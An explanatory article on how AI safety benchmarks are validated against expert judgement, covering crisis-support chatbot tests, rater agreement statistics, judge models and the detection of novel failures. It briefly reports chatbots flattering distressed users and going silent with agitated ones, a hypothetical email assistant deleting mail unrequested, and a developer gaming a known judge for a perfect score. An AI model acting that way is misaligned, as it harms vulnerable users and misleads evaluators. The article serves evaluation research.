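# Can AI safety benchmarks validated against expert consensus detect new kinds of failure?

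## What does it mean for a safety benchmark to be valid?

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring an AI system's responses to them. A typical one sends several hundred requests to a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and counts how often the model responds harmfully. Developers and buyers use the scores to compare systems and to help decide whether one is ready for use.

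Nobody has a direct measure of safety to check a safety benchmark against, so builders often ask specialists such as doctors, security researchers or crisis counsellors whether the benchmark covers the right harms and grades responses correctly. They then treat expert consensus as evidence that the benchmark works. But AI systems produce novel failure modes, meaning kinds of harmful or unintended behaviour absent from the expert knowledge behind a benchmark. Whether a benchmark that experts have approved can detect these depends partly on what "valid" means for a test, which psychologists and educational testers have argued about since at least the 1950s.

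### A benchmark taken apart

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots answer people who disclose thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, covering 23 kinds of crisis, from grief to the aftermath of a suicide attempt. Each conversation is one item. In an invented example, the user writes "everything feels heavy lately and i cant see it getting better", and the chatbot has to reply.

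Every item comes with its own list of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, and every criterion has a weight from 1 to 20. In the sample, acknowledging the user's pain without endorsing the hopelessness has weight 12, and giving the 988 crisis line (the American suicide hotline) has weight 18. The metric is the rule that turns these verdicts into a number:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. On those two criteria alone, a reply that gave the hotline and ignored the pain would earn 18 points out of 30, or 60%. Three judge models (language models that grade another system's replies) vote on each criterion, and a system's final score is its average over all items and three complete runs. The best of the 25 systems the team tested scored 88.4%, and the median system scored 71.4%.

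The construct is the property that a benchmark's builders want to measure, here the quality of a chatbot's support in a crisis. Nobody can observe that directly, so somebody has to decide what it consists of. Rein and colleagues divided it into seven dimensions: recognising the distress, responding with compassion, calming the situation, pointing to real help, stating that the chatbot is not a clinician, not moralising, and not suggesting anything harmful. Earlier safety tests in this area mostly scored whether a model refused. A test that measured only restraint would find very little wrong with the median system, which meets 94.5% of the weighted criteria for avoiding harmful suggestions and 98.2% of those for not moralising. It would miss the system's weakness at calming the situation, where it meets only 46.0%.

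*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that separates the steps between an idea and a score. The builders start with a loose background concept (good crisis support) and turn it into a systematised concept (the seven dimensions). From that they build an instrument (the items, criteria and judges), which produces measurements (88.4%). An expert can approve one step without examining another. For example, a clinician who approves every criterion has compared the instrument with the seven dimensions, but those dimensions may still omit something that matters in a crisis.

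### Kinds of validity

Reliability is how consistent a score is when the test is repeated. DistressBench does well on this, since its three runs agreed closely. But reliability alone doesn't make a score valid. A program that counted the word "sorry" in each reply would return the same total every time, and a hospital would learn almost nothing from it. Validity does require some reliability, however. Rein and colleagues also had clinicians rate the safety of each reply within a conversation, but withdrew the measure after finding that the raters agreed barely more than they would by chance.

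Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark's score supports claims about the property it is meant to measure. A benchmark can have plenty of one kind of evidence for construct validity and none of another.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover all important parts of the construct. Experts are well placed to judge this. DistressBench's coverage is reasonably good, with 20 to 41 items for each kind of crisis, but it has gaps. The test is in English, its criteria are based on American crisis services, and 416 of its 419 conversations with more than one user message have exactly three user messages.

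Criterion validity is the degree to which scores track an outcome measured independently of the test, such as harm to actual users. Predictive validity is the same thing for a later outcome, such as whether chatbots that score badly this year leave more users without help next year. Rein and colleagues do not claim such a link, because clinicians invented all the conversations, and found only weak evidence that the score matches clinicians' overall impression of a reply. A carefully built, expert-written benchmark can therefore have a good deal of content evidence but no evidence about outcomes. For failures that nobody has described, the lack of outcome evidence is probably the most serious gap, because a record of what happened to users could contradict the judgment of the panel that approved the test.

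Two further kinds of validity concern how a test's scores relate to those of other tests. Convergent validity means that scores agree with those from other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that they do not follow measures of a different construct too closely. For example, two crisis tests should rank chatbots in roughly the same order, but if a crisis test ranked them exactly as a general-knowledge quiz does, that would suggest it was measuring general ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks, including safety tests. Convergent validity is limited as evidence that a benchmark can detect new kinds of failure, because two tests built from the same list of harms will tend to agree and to share the list's omissions.

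### Two ways for a score to mislead

The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), described two threats to construct validity and held that both operate in every assessment. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out part of what it claims to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, the scores rise and fall with something other than the construct. Messick's example of the latter is a test of subject knowledge that demands so much reading that poor readers get lower marks than their knowledge deserves. It can also make a test too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading exam. (The equivalent for a language model is a test item that was in its training data.)

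Reply length is likely an irrelevant influence on DistressBench scores. Longer replies to the same item tend to score higher, with a correlation of 0.43. The top system writes the longest replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 across all systems. A simple adjustment for length drops it from first place to seventh. Rein and colleagues point out that this adjustment may overcorrect, since naming a crisis line or building a safety plan takes more words. Messick expected such disputes and called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious".

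A refusal test can have the same problem. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of 81 models on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, a quarter of which ask for copyrighted text. Readers might take a model's HarmBench score as a measure of how consistently it refuses. But the paper found that separate scales for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and copyright requests predicted withheld results better than any single scale it tried. At least for these 81 models, the total score combines several tendencies, so two models with the same total may differ in how they handle a dangerous request.

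Underrepresentation is the more important threat for novel failures, and it is common. *DistressBench* was created in response to tests that measured only refusal. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the benchmarks it surveyed use isolated, single-turn exchanges. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that existing crisis tests query models through the developer's interface, whereas companion apps add their own instructions to the model and are designed to keep users engaged.

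Of the two threats, missing items are also harder to detect. Rein and colleagues could detect the effect of length because they had the replies and could count the words. A missing item produces no reply to analyse, so improving the judges or recruiting more of them does not help find it. Messick stated explicitly that expert judgements of a test's relevance cannot establish validity by themselves. Relevance is also easier to judge than coverage. A clinician can see from an item whether it concerns crisis support, but has to rely on memory and imagination to say which items are missing.

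### Validating a claim

Most modern theorists consider it a mistake to call a test itself valid. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) argues that testers validate a proposed interpretation or use of the scores. The top score on DistressBench, for example, directly supports the claim that the system met 88.4% of the weighted criteria on these items. The claim that this system supports people in crisis better than its rivals do needs more evidence, including some answer to the worry about length. The claim that a clinic could safely offer it to patients needs evidence about patients, and Rein and colleagues say that a high score does not justify such a product. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which compares another crisis test with clinicians' ratings, likewise cautions against treating that test as a comprehensive certification.

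Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. On his account, a refusal benchmark could be a poor basis for releasing a product and still measure refusal well. The psychologist Denny Borsboom, whose definition Stewart and colleagues adopt, sets a stricter condition: a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The HarmBench total does badly by that standard if read as a measure of a single tendency to refuse, though Stewart and colleagues allow that a composite score can still be good enough for ranking overall safety.

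The choice between these theories matters less for novel failures than it might seem. On any of them, a perfect safety score supports something like "none of these failures appeared under these conditions". To conclude that "this system has no serious failures", we also need an argument that the items cover the ways the system could fail. That coverage is in doubt when some of those ways are unknown.

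### What benchmark papers report

Benchmark builders often leave out much of this argument. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. For each paper, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon the benchmark is said to measure (here called the construct), the task, the metric and the claims based on the results.

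Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, with "harmlessness" as a typical example, so roughly 37% of all the papers defined something whose meaning is disputed. Just over half, 53.4%, offered evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers counted even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on similar phenomena, the closest the review comes to convergent evidence, and only 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, the closest it comes to evidence from real use.

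Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without them, a reader cannot tell a real difference from noise. When Rein and colleagues tested the 24 gaps between neighbours in their own ranking, only 11 were statistically significant.

These figures describe language-model benchmarks in general. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the sample, and the review left out tests that companies release without peer review, which probably include some of the safety tests that matter most in practice. Safety benchmarks probably don't do much better on definitions, because their terms are so contested, but the review does not establish this.

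### Four degrees of novelty

Whether a benchmark can detect new failures depends on the sense in which they are new. It helps to ask whether the benchmark's existing criteria would flag a failure if it appeared in a response, and whether experts would recognise it on sight.

| Degree | The failure is... | Would the criteria flag it? | Would experts recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a new example of a listed harm | Yes | Yes |
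| Second | a new kind of harm that existing criteria still catch | Yes | Usually |
| Third | a new kind of harm that the criteria pass | No | Yes |
| Fourth | a new kind of harm that experts do not yet see as one | No | No |

When a chatbot shames a user in words no tester has seen before, that is a failure of the first degree, because DistressBench already has criteria against moralising.

A case from the same study illustrates the second and third degrees. One system that Rein and colleagues tested returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. It did so in 34.2% of those in which the user grew more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. If nobody had thought of silence as a harm beforehand, this failure would be of the second degree for DistressBench, which scores an empty reply as zero. It would be of the third degree for a test that scores refusal, because such a test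 counts every silence as a pass, while any crisis counsellor would see the problem immediately. The degree of a failure therefore depends on the benchmark and on what experts know at the time.

The table covers only failures that have already appeared in front of a grader. Elicitation is the separate task of providing the input or situation in which a failure occurs, while recognition is classifying the behaviour as a failure once someone has observed it. Rein and colleagues also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one model misbehave. According to the team, this model passes conventional single-turn refusal tests. However, 18 of the 20 conversations contained at least one violation, most often flattering agreement with the user. The sessions were adversarial and used a single model, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary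 use. The testers recognised these failures easily, but a single-turn refusal test would have missed them because it has no long conversation in which they could develop and no criterion for flattery.

Nobody can give a current example of a failure of the fourth degree, because an expert who could would already recognise it, so any example has to be hypothetical. Suppose that clinicians rate a chatbot's replies as good, but the people who received those replies do worse over the following year, for reasons nobody understands. Exposing this failure would require following the users, because neither more items of the same sort nor a larger panel reading the same transcripts with the same knowledge would reveal it.

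## How are benchmarks checked against expert judgement?

Without data on what happens to users, benchmark builders rely on experts at several stages. The experts may choose the harm categories, write or review the test items, label a sample of responses and resolve their disagreements. The builders then compare a judge model's grades with the experts' labels, and if the two agree closely enough, the judge model grades the remaining responses. A benchmark called "expert-validated" may have gone through all of these steps or only one.

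### From harm categories to automatic grades

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots from the nonprofit MLCommons. Version 1.0 covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crimes, privacy, and suicide and self-harm (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). A working group that anyone could join chose the categories by consensus. Most of its members were researchers and engineers, and they could learn from an earlier version, 0.5. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the builders of version 0.5 had listed ways it could give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 people then worked on fixing them.

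A written standard defines an unacceptable response in each category. In the self-harm category, for example, a chatbot may give information about suicide but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The people who label responses must set aside their personal views and apply only the standard. When a response contains medical, legal, financial or electoral advice, they check whether it includes a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true.

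The disclaimer rule makes agreement easy because almost anyone can spot a disclaimer. Judging the medical advice itself takes a doctor, and doctors may differ. But under this rule a chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose, add a line about consulting a pharmacist, and pass in this category. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the gap and list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark does not cover. In the earlier table's terms, this would be a failure of the third degree, because any pharmacist would recognise it and yet the response meets the criteria.

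Three suppliers wrote 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for a confidential official test. Each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard category. Fifteen volunteers then checked whether the prompts were realistic. Each read 30 to 50, so together they read at most 750.

Doctors played a much larger part in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and that physicians wrote the criteria for its 5,000 conversations. The physicians make their judgements before any chatbot replies, so a grader only has to decide whether a reply meets a criterion, which is much easier than deciding whether the reply is good. The survey also reports that leading models doubled their average scores within a year, while worst-case performance remained about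 a third lower and behaviour in emergencies was still unreliable.

AIR 2024, another safety benchmark, takes its harm categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies rather than from an expert panel, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. Only 38% of the 210 benchmarks in that review explicitly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or societal standard.

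MLCommons then hired two companies to label a sample of chatbot responses as violating or not violating the standard. Three raters judged each response, and the majority decided its label. This is a simple way to resolve disagreement, but it discards information, because a response that split the raters two to one gets the same label as one on which all three agreed.

The choice of raters also matters. As part of the same project, a Stanford psychiatry lab used clinical expertise to label self-harm responses that an average annotator might miss. If ordinary annotators do miss some of these, a judge model trained on their labels will probably miss them too.

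AILuminate's judge is a group of language models, and a program combines their verdicts. MLCommons keeps the details secret, because a developer who had the judge could use it to filter a chatbot's answers and earn a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe. The builders tuned the judge to avoid passing violating responses, so it wrongly flags many acceptable ones. Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge's errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. The benchmark has five grades, from Poor to Excellent, and for some systems the margin of error spans more than one grade.

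### Agreement beyond chance

Benchmark builders need a measure of inter-rater agreement to say whether raters agree "closely enough". The obvious measure is the percentage of responses that raters label the same way, but it can be badly misleading when most responses are safe.

Suppose two experts each label 100 responses:

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 10 | 8 | 18 |
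| **Rater A: safe** | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| **Total** | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 85 responses, so raw agreement is 0.85. But both call most responses safe, and they would often coincide even if neither had read anything. Rater A says "unsafe" 18% of the time and Rater B 17%. If they handed out labels at random at those rates, they would agree with probability

$$p_e = 0.18 \times 0.17 + 0.82 \times 0.83 \approx 0.71$$

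Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} \approx 0.48$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The lower figure describes these two raters more fairly, because at least one of them flagged 25 responses as unsafe and they agreed on only 10 of those. A third rater who called everything safe would agree with Rater A 82% of the time but have a kappa of exactly 0.

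Kappa also depends on how common unsafe responses are. If the same raters had agreed on 42 unsafe and 43 safe responses and disagreed on the other 15, raw agreement would still be 0.85, but kappa would be about 0.70. This makes kappas from different benchmarks hard to compare.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, and for ordered scales as well as categories. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the responses. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and a negative value means the raters disagreed more than shuffled ratings would. The intraclass correlation (ICC), used for numerical scores, estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or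 random error. An ICC of 0.3 means that share is about 30%.

The conventional cut-offs for alpha, such as 0.67 or 0.70, are rules of thumb. A benchmark builder can't use them to decide how much disagreement is tolerable when the question is whether a chatbot has endangered someone.

### Clinicians who largely agreed

Spring Health, a company that employs clinicians, built VERA-MH to test chatbots on mental health. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes the aim as a clinically validated evaluation, starting with suicide risk. One language model plays a user, the chatbot under test replies, and a judge model rates the conversation on five dimensions: detecting the risk, asking about it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of AI. The judge rates each dimension as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm,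 or not relevant.

The validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, used 90 simulated conversations between ten invented user profiles and three chatbots. Six of the company's clinicians took part, and three of them rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it. The rating form had 30 fairly concrete items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about safety when needed.

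Agreement among the clinicians (alpha) was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82. All three gave the same rating in 74.7% of the 450 cases (90 conversations rated on five dimensions). In all but one of the other cases, two clinicians agreed and the team used their rating. In the remaining case, all three ratings differed and the team used the psychologist's.

The most common disagreement between clinicians, at 27.5% of all disagreeing pairs, was between a rating of best practice and a rating of high potential for harm. This is partly because the most severe problem on a dimension determines the whole rating, so two clinicians who differ on a single item can end up at opposite ends of the scale. The team concedes that this could undermine the test's construct validity.

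The clinicians also checked the items by judging how much risk each simulated user presented and how openly the user disclosed it. Their ratings matched the intended level of risk 71.6% of the time, but the intended level of openness only 36.5% of the time. The mismatch on openness matters because guarded users are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise. A conversation meant to test whether the chatbot picks up vague hints may contain a plain statement instead, and high agreement on the chatbot's grade would not reveal the problem.

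The 0.77 figure is probably optimistic, because the clinicians all worked for Spring Health, trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The researchers, who also work for Spring Health and hold equity in it, acknowledge that shared habits and risk policies may have inflated the agreement, and they call for a repeat with outside clinicians.

### Psychiatrists who did not

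Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented mental-health prompts. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

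The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the factor, and a common rule of thumb counts values below 0.40 as poor. Pooled over all factors it was 0.269, so roughly 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between responses. An ICC is also low when the responses hardly differ in quality, and the psychiatrists' scores typically deviated by only about half a point on the five-point scale. Even so, scores like these are a weak basis for saying that one response is safer than another.

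Alpha was lowest, at -0.203, for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which concerns how clearly a chatbot states its limits. Three other factors also had negative values, but those were close enough to zero to be chance. Alpha was negative for this factor because the psychiatrists had very different baselines. They did not rank the responses in opposite orders, since the ICC was slightly above zero. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Rater A spread scores over 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 responses that Rater A scored as 4, Rater C scored 163 as 2. If one rater always gave 4 and another always gave 2, alpha would be close to -1, even though each was perfectly consistent.

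Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was highest on the most dangerous topics, suicide and self-harm. However, the average deviation was 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, but 0.602 for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. It was lowest, at 0.461, for responses that risked punishing behaviour related to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these three experts agreed poorly on everything than that experts agree less when the stakes are higher.

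The team then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes to find out why. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and generally passed it if it couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure if it drove the person away. Expert C emphasised cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied on boundaries if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

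Both positions on boundaries are reasonable, and rereading the transcripts would not show which is right. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies, not measurement error.

Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, are too few to fully support that conclusion. Only one represented each philosophy, so the study can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the person. Expert C's strict reading of one factor accounts for much of the most striking statistic, and another psychiatrist with the same concern for culture might have read that factor differently. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show how consistent their ratings would be over time. The interviews took place after the ratings, and people tend to give more coherent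 reasons for past choices than they had at the time. Jafari and colleagues present the study as an existence proof and ask for replication. It does show that qualified experts can share a rubric and a training session and still disagree badly.

### Why the panels differed

The two studies differ in too many ways for one cause to explain the gap, but the rubrics probably account for much of it. VERA-MH scores whether a chatbot did particular things, whereas Jafari's psychiatrists had to place a reply on a general scale of empathy or harm. The near-chance agreement on overall safety in DistressBench fits this pattern.

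The boundaries factor shows how a detailed rubric produces agreement. VERA-MH's rubric lists failing to disclose the chatbot's AI status, or to remind the user of it, as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. Experts A and C disagreed about almost exactly this question. If they had both used the VERA-MH form, they might well have given the same rating, even if Expert A still thought the reminder unnecessary, because the form's authors had already decided how to rate a missing reminder.

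High agreement in a study of this kind therefore shows that clinicians can apply a standard consistently. The raters in the VERA-MH study weren't asked whether they would have chosen that standard. The benchmark's builders did consult outside clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts when they wrote the rubric, which is some evidence that the standard is widely acceptable. But those comments came from people who chose to respond, and the alpha of 0.77 measures only how consistently the raters applied the rubric. A reader who sees only the alpha may take it as evidence that the standard is widely acceptable too.

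### Checking the judge model

Once builders have expert labels, they can test whether a judge model reproduces them. In the VERA-MH study, the main judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' majority rating with an alpha of 0.81. Three other judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark, treats this comparison as evidence of criterion validity, with human ratings as the criterion. Human ratings are a weaker criterion than user outcomes, partly because the clinicians and the judge follow the same rubric, so both will tend to miss what it leaves out.

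Overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. The four judges caught between 77.4% and 84.9% of the cases that a majority of clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the fewest despite having the highest overall agreement with the clinicians, and GPT-5.2 caught the most with somewhat lower agreement. The differences between the judges' alphas are within the margin of error, so this is no reason to prefer either model. The results do suggest that builders should report missed harms separately, because a judge can have a high alpha from the many routine cases and still miss a fifth of the dangerous ones.

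A judge's accuracy may depend on whose responses it grades. GPT-4o's alpha with the clinicians was 0.92 on its own conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's. This gap may reflect how hard the responses were to grade rather than the judge's familiarity with its own style, since the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o, and in practice rounds the team had noticed less consistent ratings for chatbots that gave longer, more complicated replies. With only 30 conversations per chatbot, these comparisons are rough. Jafari and colleagues also found that the amount and type of disagreement varied with the model that had written the response. A judge that matched experts on older chatbots may therefore need to be checked again on newer ones.

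Judge models do best when the question is simple. AIR 2024 mainly asks whether a model refused a request, and its judge reached a kappa of 0.86 against human labels. Interpreting implied meaning is harder. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review by Yu and colleagues, illustrates this with a small trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health, built to show how the review's recommendations would work in practice. The benchmark's simulated teenagers disclose problems directly, hint at them, hide them in role-play or reveal them over several messages. Experts helped decide how much weight to give each level of severity. A judge model then scored the replies on five therapeutic skills, such as building a working relationship with the user.

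The judge exactly matched expert judgement on 77% of 30 sampled items. This is a limited check because the sample is small and the figure isn't corrected for agreement by chance. If each item counts once, the judge matched on 23 of the 30 items, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

The pattern of errors is more informative than the percentage. The judge and the expert mostly disagreed when the expert inferred something that the text did not state. Suppose a teenager writes, "gave my brother my guitar, he'll look after it better than me". A clinician may recognise a possible warning of suicide, while a judge that relies on the literal meaning would classify the message as generosity. Errors like these don't cancel out over many items, because they cluster in the conversations where the user is least explicit. A chatbot that made the same mistake would also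 get a better grade than it deserved.

They also limit what the trial benchmark can show about differences between chatbots. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, 12.5% of replies from each of two models fell below the standard for "good", compared with 9.7% for a third. That gap is small given that the judge disagreed with the expert on nearly a quarter of the sample. Some of those disagreements may not have changed whether a reply met the standard, but 30 items are too few to tell. Yu and colleagues also estimate that one model's potential for harm in these scenarios is about 14 times another's. That estimate depends less on the judge, because both models had the same 12.5% rate and the difference mainly reflects how many teenagers use each product.

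### Defect or information

Benchmark builders disagree about what low agreement means. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks in universities or companies. One considered reliability a minimum condition for validity and wanted the field to work harder at it. Another, who worked on mental health, described long group discussions and several rounds of labelling to get clinical experts to agree. A third thought that people in different parts of the world would reasonably disagree about what counts as a harmful stereotype, and that a good benchmark should cover the range of views instead of enforcing one.

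Interviews with five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common each view is. Expert judgement also goes out of date, because a benchmark that isn't updated keeps the experts' view of harm from when it was published, while chatbots and their users change. Only one of the five had updated a benchmark after publishing it. The others cited the cost and the lack of incentive, and one said he didn't know whether anybody used his.

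Disagreement between raters can be a defect or useful information, depending on its source, and different remedies address different sources. A clearer rubric helps when raters have misunderstood the question, and can also help when they lack facts. Expert B told Jafari and colleagues that raters have to imagine who is receiving a reply and may imagine different people. Stating the user's age and circumstances in the test item would remove some of that variation with little effort. But builders can also raise agreement by asking narrower questions. *VERA-MH* (2026) credits its agreement partly to "the scoping down of questions", and AILuminate's disclaimer rule works in a similar way. Some benchmarks go further and remove contested items. Narrower questions may be worthwhile in a test of known harms, but they reduce the chance that raters will use their wider knowledge to catch something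 the builders left out.

Larger panels help when the variation is random. If $r_1$ is the ICC for one rater, a standard formula gives the ICC for the average of $k$ similar raters:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

For the boundaries factor, $r_1$ is 0.087, and averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists raises reliability only to 0.22. Reaching 0.75, which is excellent by the usual rule of thumb, would take about 32 psychiatrists. Active listening, the factor with the best agreement, would need 8. These panels are large compared with those in the studies here, but they are feasible. HealthBench used 262 physicians, so a well-funded developer can recruit many more.

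Thirty-two psychiatrists would give a repeatable average score for boundaries, but if half of them thought like Expert A and half like Expert C, a reply might get a 3 that hardly any of them thought was right. A panel with a different mix would produce a different but equally repeatable score. Jafari and colleagues argue on these grounds that more raters cannot resolve the disagreement. That seems right if the goal is one correct score. A larger panel would still help show whether Expert C's position is rare or common among psychiatrists, which a panel of three cannot do.

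Structured elicitation methods collect expert judgements in a fixed sequence. Typically, each expert answers privately, sees the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and then gives a revised answer. This can correct plain mistakes, such as a rater overlooking a crisis number at the end of a long reply, while limiting the influence of the most senior or most confident expert. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would settle disputes like the one over boundaries, because one expert would have to give up a professional conviction and prolonged discussion might end up measuring conformity. This objection applies mainly to procedures that require a single final answer. If the builders keep both the private and the revised answers, they can see which disagreements persist after experts exchange reasons. Jafari and colleagues propose a related step, in which experts declare their clinical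 approach before rating.

When experts still disagree, reporting the spread of their judgements is more honest than reporting an average. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as scores of 1, 3 and 5, but in the second case one expert may have seen a serious danger. The spread can also show whose judgement a single label would override. Yu and colleagues cite work in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and they warn that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm. Jafari and colleagues suggest that builders calculate agreement separately for each factor, average scores only where agreement is adequate, and send the most contested responses for human review.

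A spread of expert judgements is less convenient than a single score because it doesn't produce a simple ranking, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot still has to decide how many worried experts are enough to stop the release. A crisis line could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't do the same because it doesn't know whether the next user is just curious or in danger.

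## What can agreement with experts show about undescribed failures?

Suppose a benchmark passes all of these checks, with clinicians agreeing on the labels and the judge model reproducing them almost perfectly. That agreement covers only responses that both the clinicians and the judge have graded. To learn anything about failures nobody has described, we need some reason to think the agreement extends to responses neither has seen.

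Agreement with experts alone doesn't show whether a benchmark can detect failures that nobody has described. Two chatbots, A and B, could give word-for-word the same reply to every item in a crisis benchmark and differ only with users who come back every day for several weeks. Chatbot A keeps encouraging these users to see their friends, while chatbot B gradually encourages them to rely on it instead. No item in the benchmark lasts several weeks, so the experts and the judge assess the same text for both chatbots. Kappa, alpha and the final score are identical, so a buyer couldn't use them to tell which chatbot is safer.

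The same problem arises with judge models. Suppose experts and a judge model label the same 500 responses. Every statistic of agreement between them depends only on the pairs of labels for those responses. Two judges that give the same labels to all 500 therefore get the same kappa, however much they differ on other responses. For example, one might flag chatbot B's behaviour in the third week and the other might pass it. Hiring more experts or choosing a better statistic doesn't help, because the comparison still covers the same 500 responses. Adding responses helps only if some of the new ones contain the behaviour.

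The long DistressBench conversations came close to a real example. According to the team, the model that misbehaved in most of these conversations passes single-turn refusal tests. A model without that weakness could also pass those tests, so passing doesn't show whether a model has it.

This argument is purely logical and easy to take too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a mathematical version, in which infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each new point rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many others. The entry adds that nothing follows directly from this for most of science, because scientists rarely just fit curves to points. Testers also know more than their data points. If a chatbot handles 40 varied conversations about grief well, they can reasonably expect it to handle the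 next one. But that expectation comes from what they know about how chatbots behave in similar conversations, and an agreement statistic adds nothing to it. Testers usually know much less about how a chatbot will behave in a kind of conversation unlike any they have tested.

### From behaviour to detection

Three things have to happen before a test detects a failure. The test has to elicit the failure, its records have to include the relevant behaviour, and a grader has to recognise that behaviour as a failure. For a system that has the failure, the probability that one run of a benchmark detects it is

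$$P(\text{detected}) = P(\text{elicited}) \times P(\text{recorded} \mid \text{elicited}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{recorded})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". With an ordinary chatbot, recording is rarely a problem because the transcript contains everything the chatbot wrote. It matters more for a system that can also act, since a log of its final messages may omit what it did.

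A hypothetical assistant manages a user's email. One listed failure is writing a threatening message on request. The benchmark includes many such requests, the log keeps every message, and the judge rarely misses a threat. When the mailbox is nearly full, the assistant also deletes old messages that it classes as unimportant, a fault nobody has thought of. Few test mailboxes are nearly full, the log captures only some deletions, and the graders look mainly for harmful text.

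| | Threatening message (listed) | Unrequested deletion (novel) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Recorded, given elicited | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Recognised, given recorded | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| **Detected** | **0.855** | **0.01** |

The figures are made up, and nobody could measure those in the right-hand column before somebody had described the failure. The example still helps to compare improvements. Perfect graders would raise the chance of detecting the deletions from 1% to only 2.5%. If the builders instead filled most of the test mailboxes, raising the chance of elicitation to 0.90, the chance of detection would rise to 18% with the same mediocre graders.

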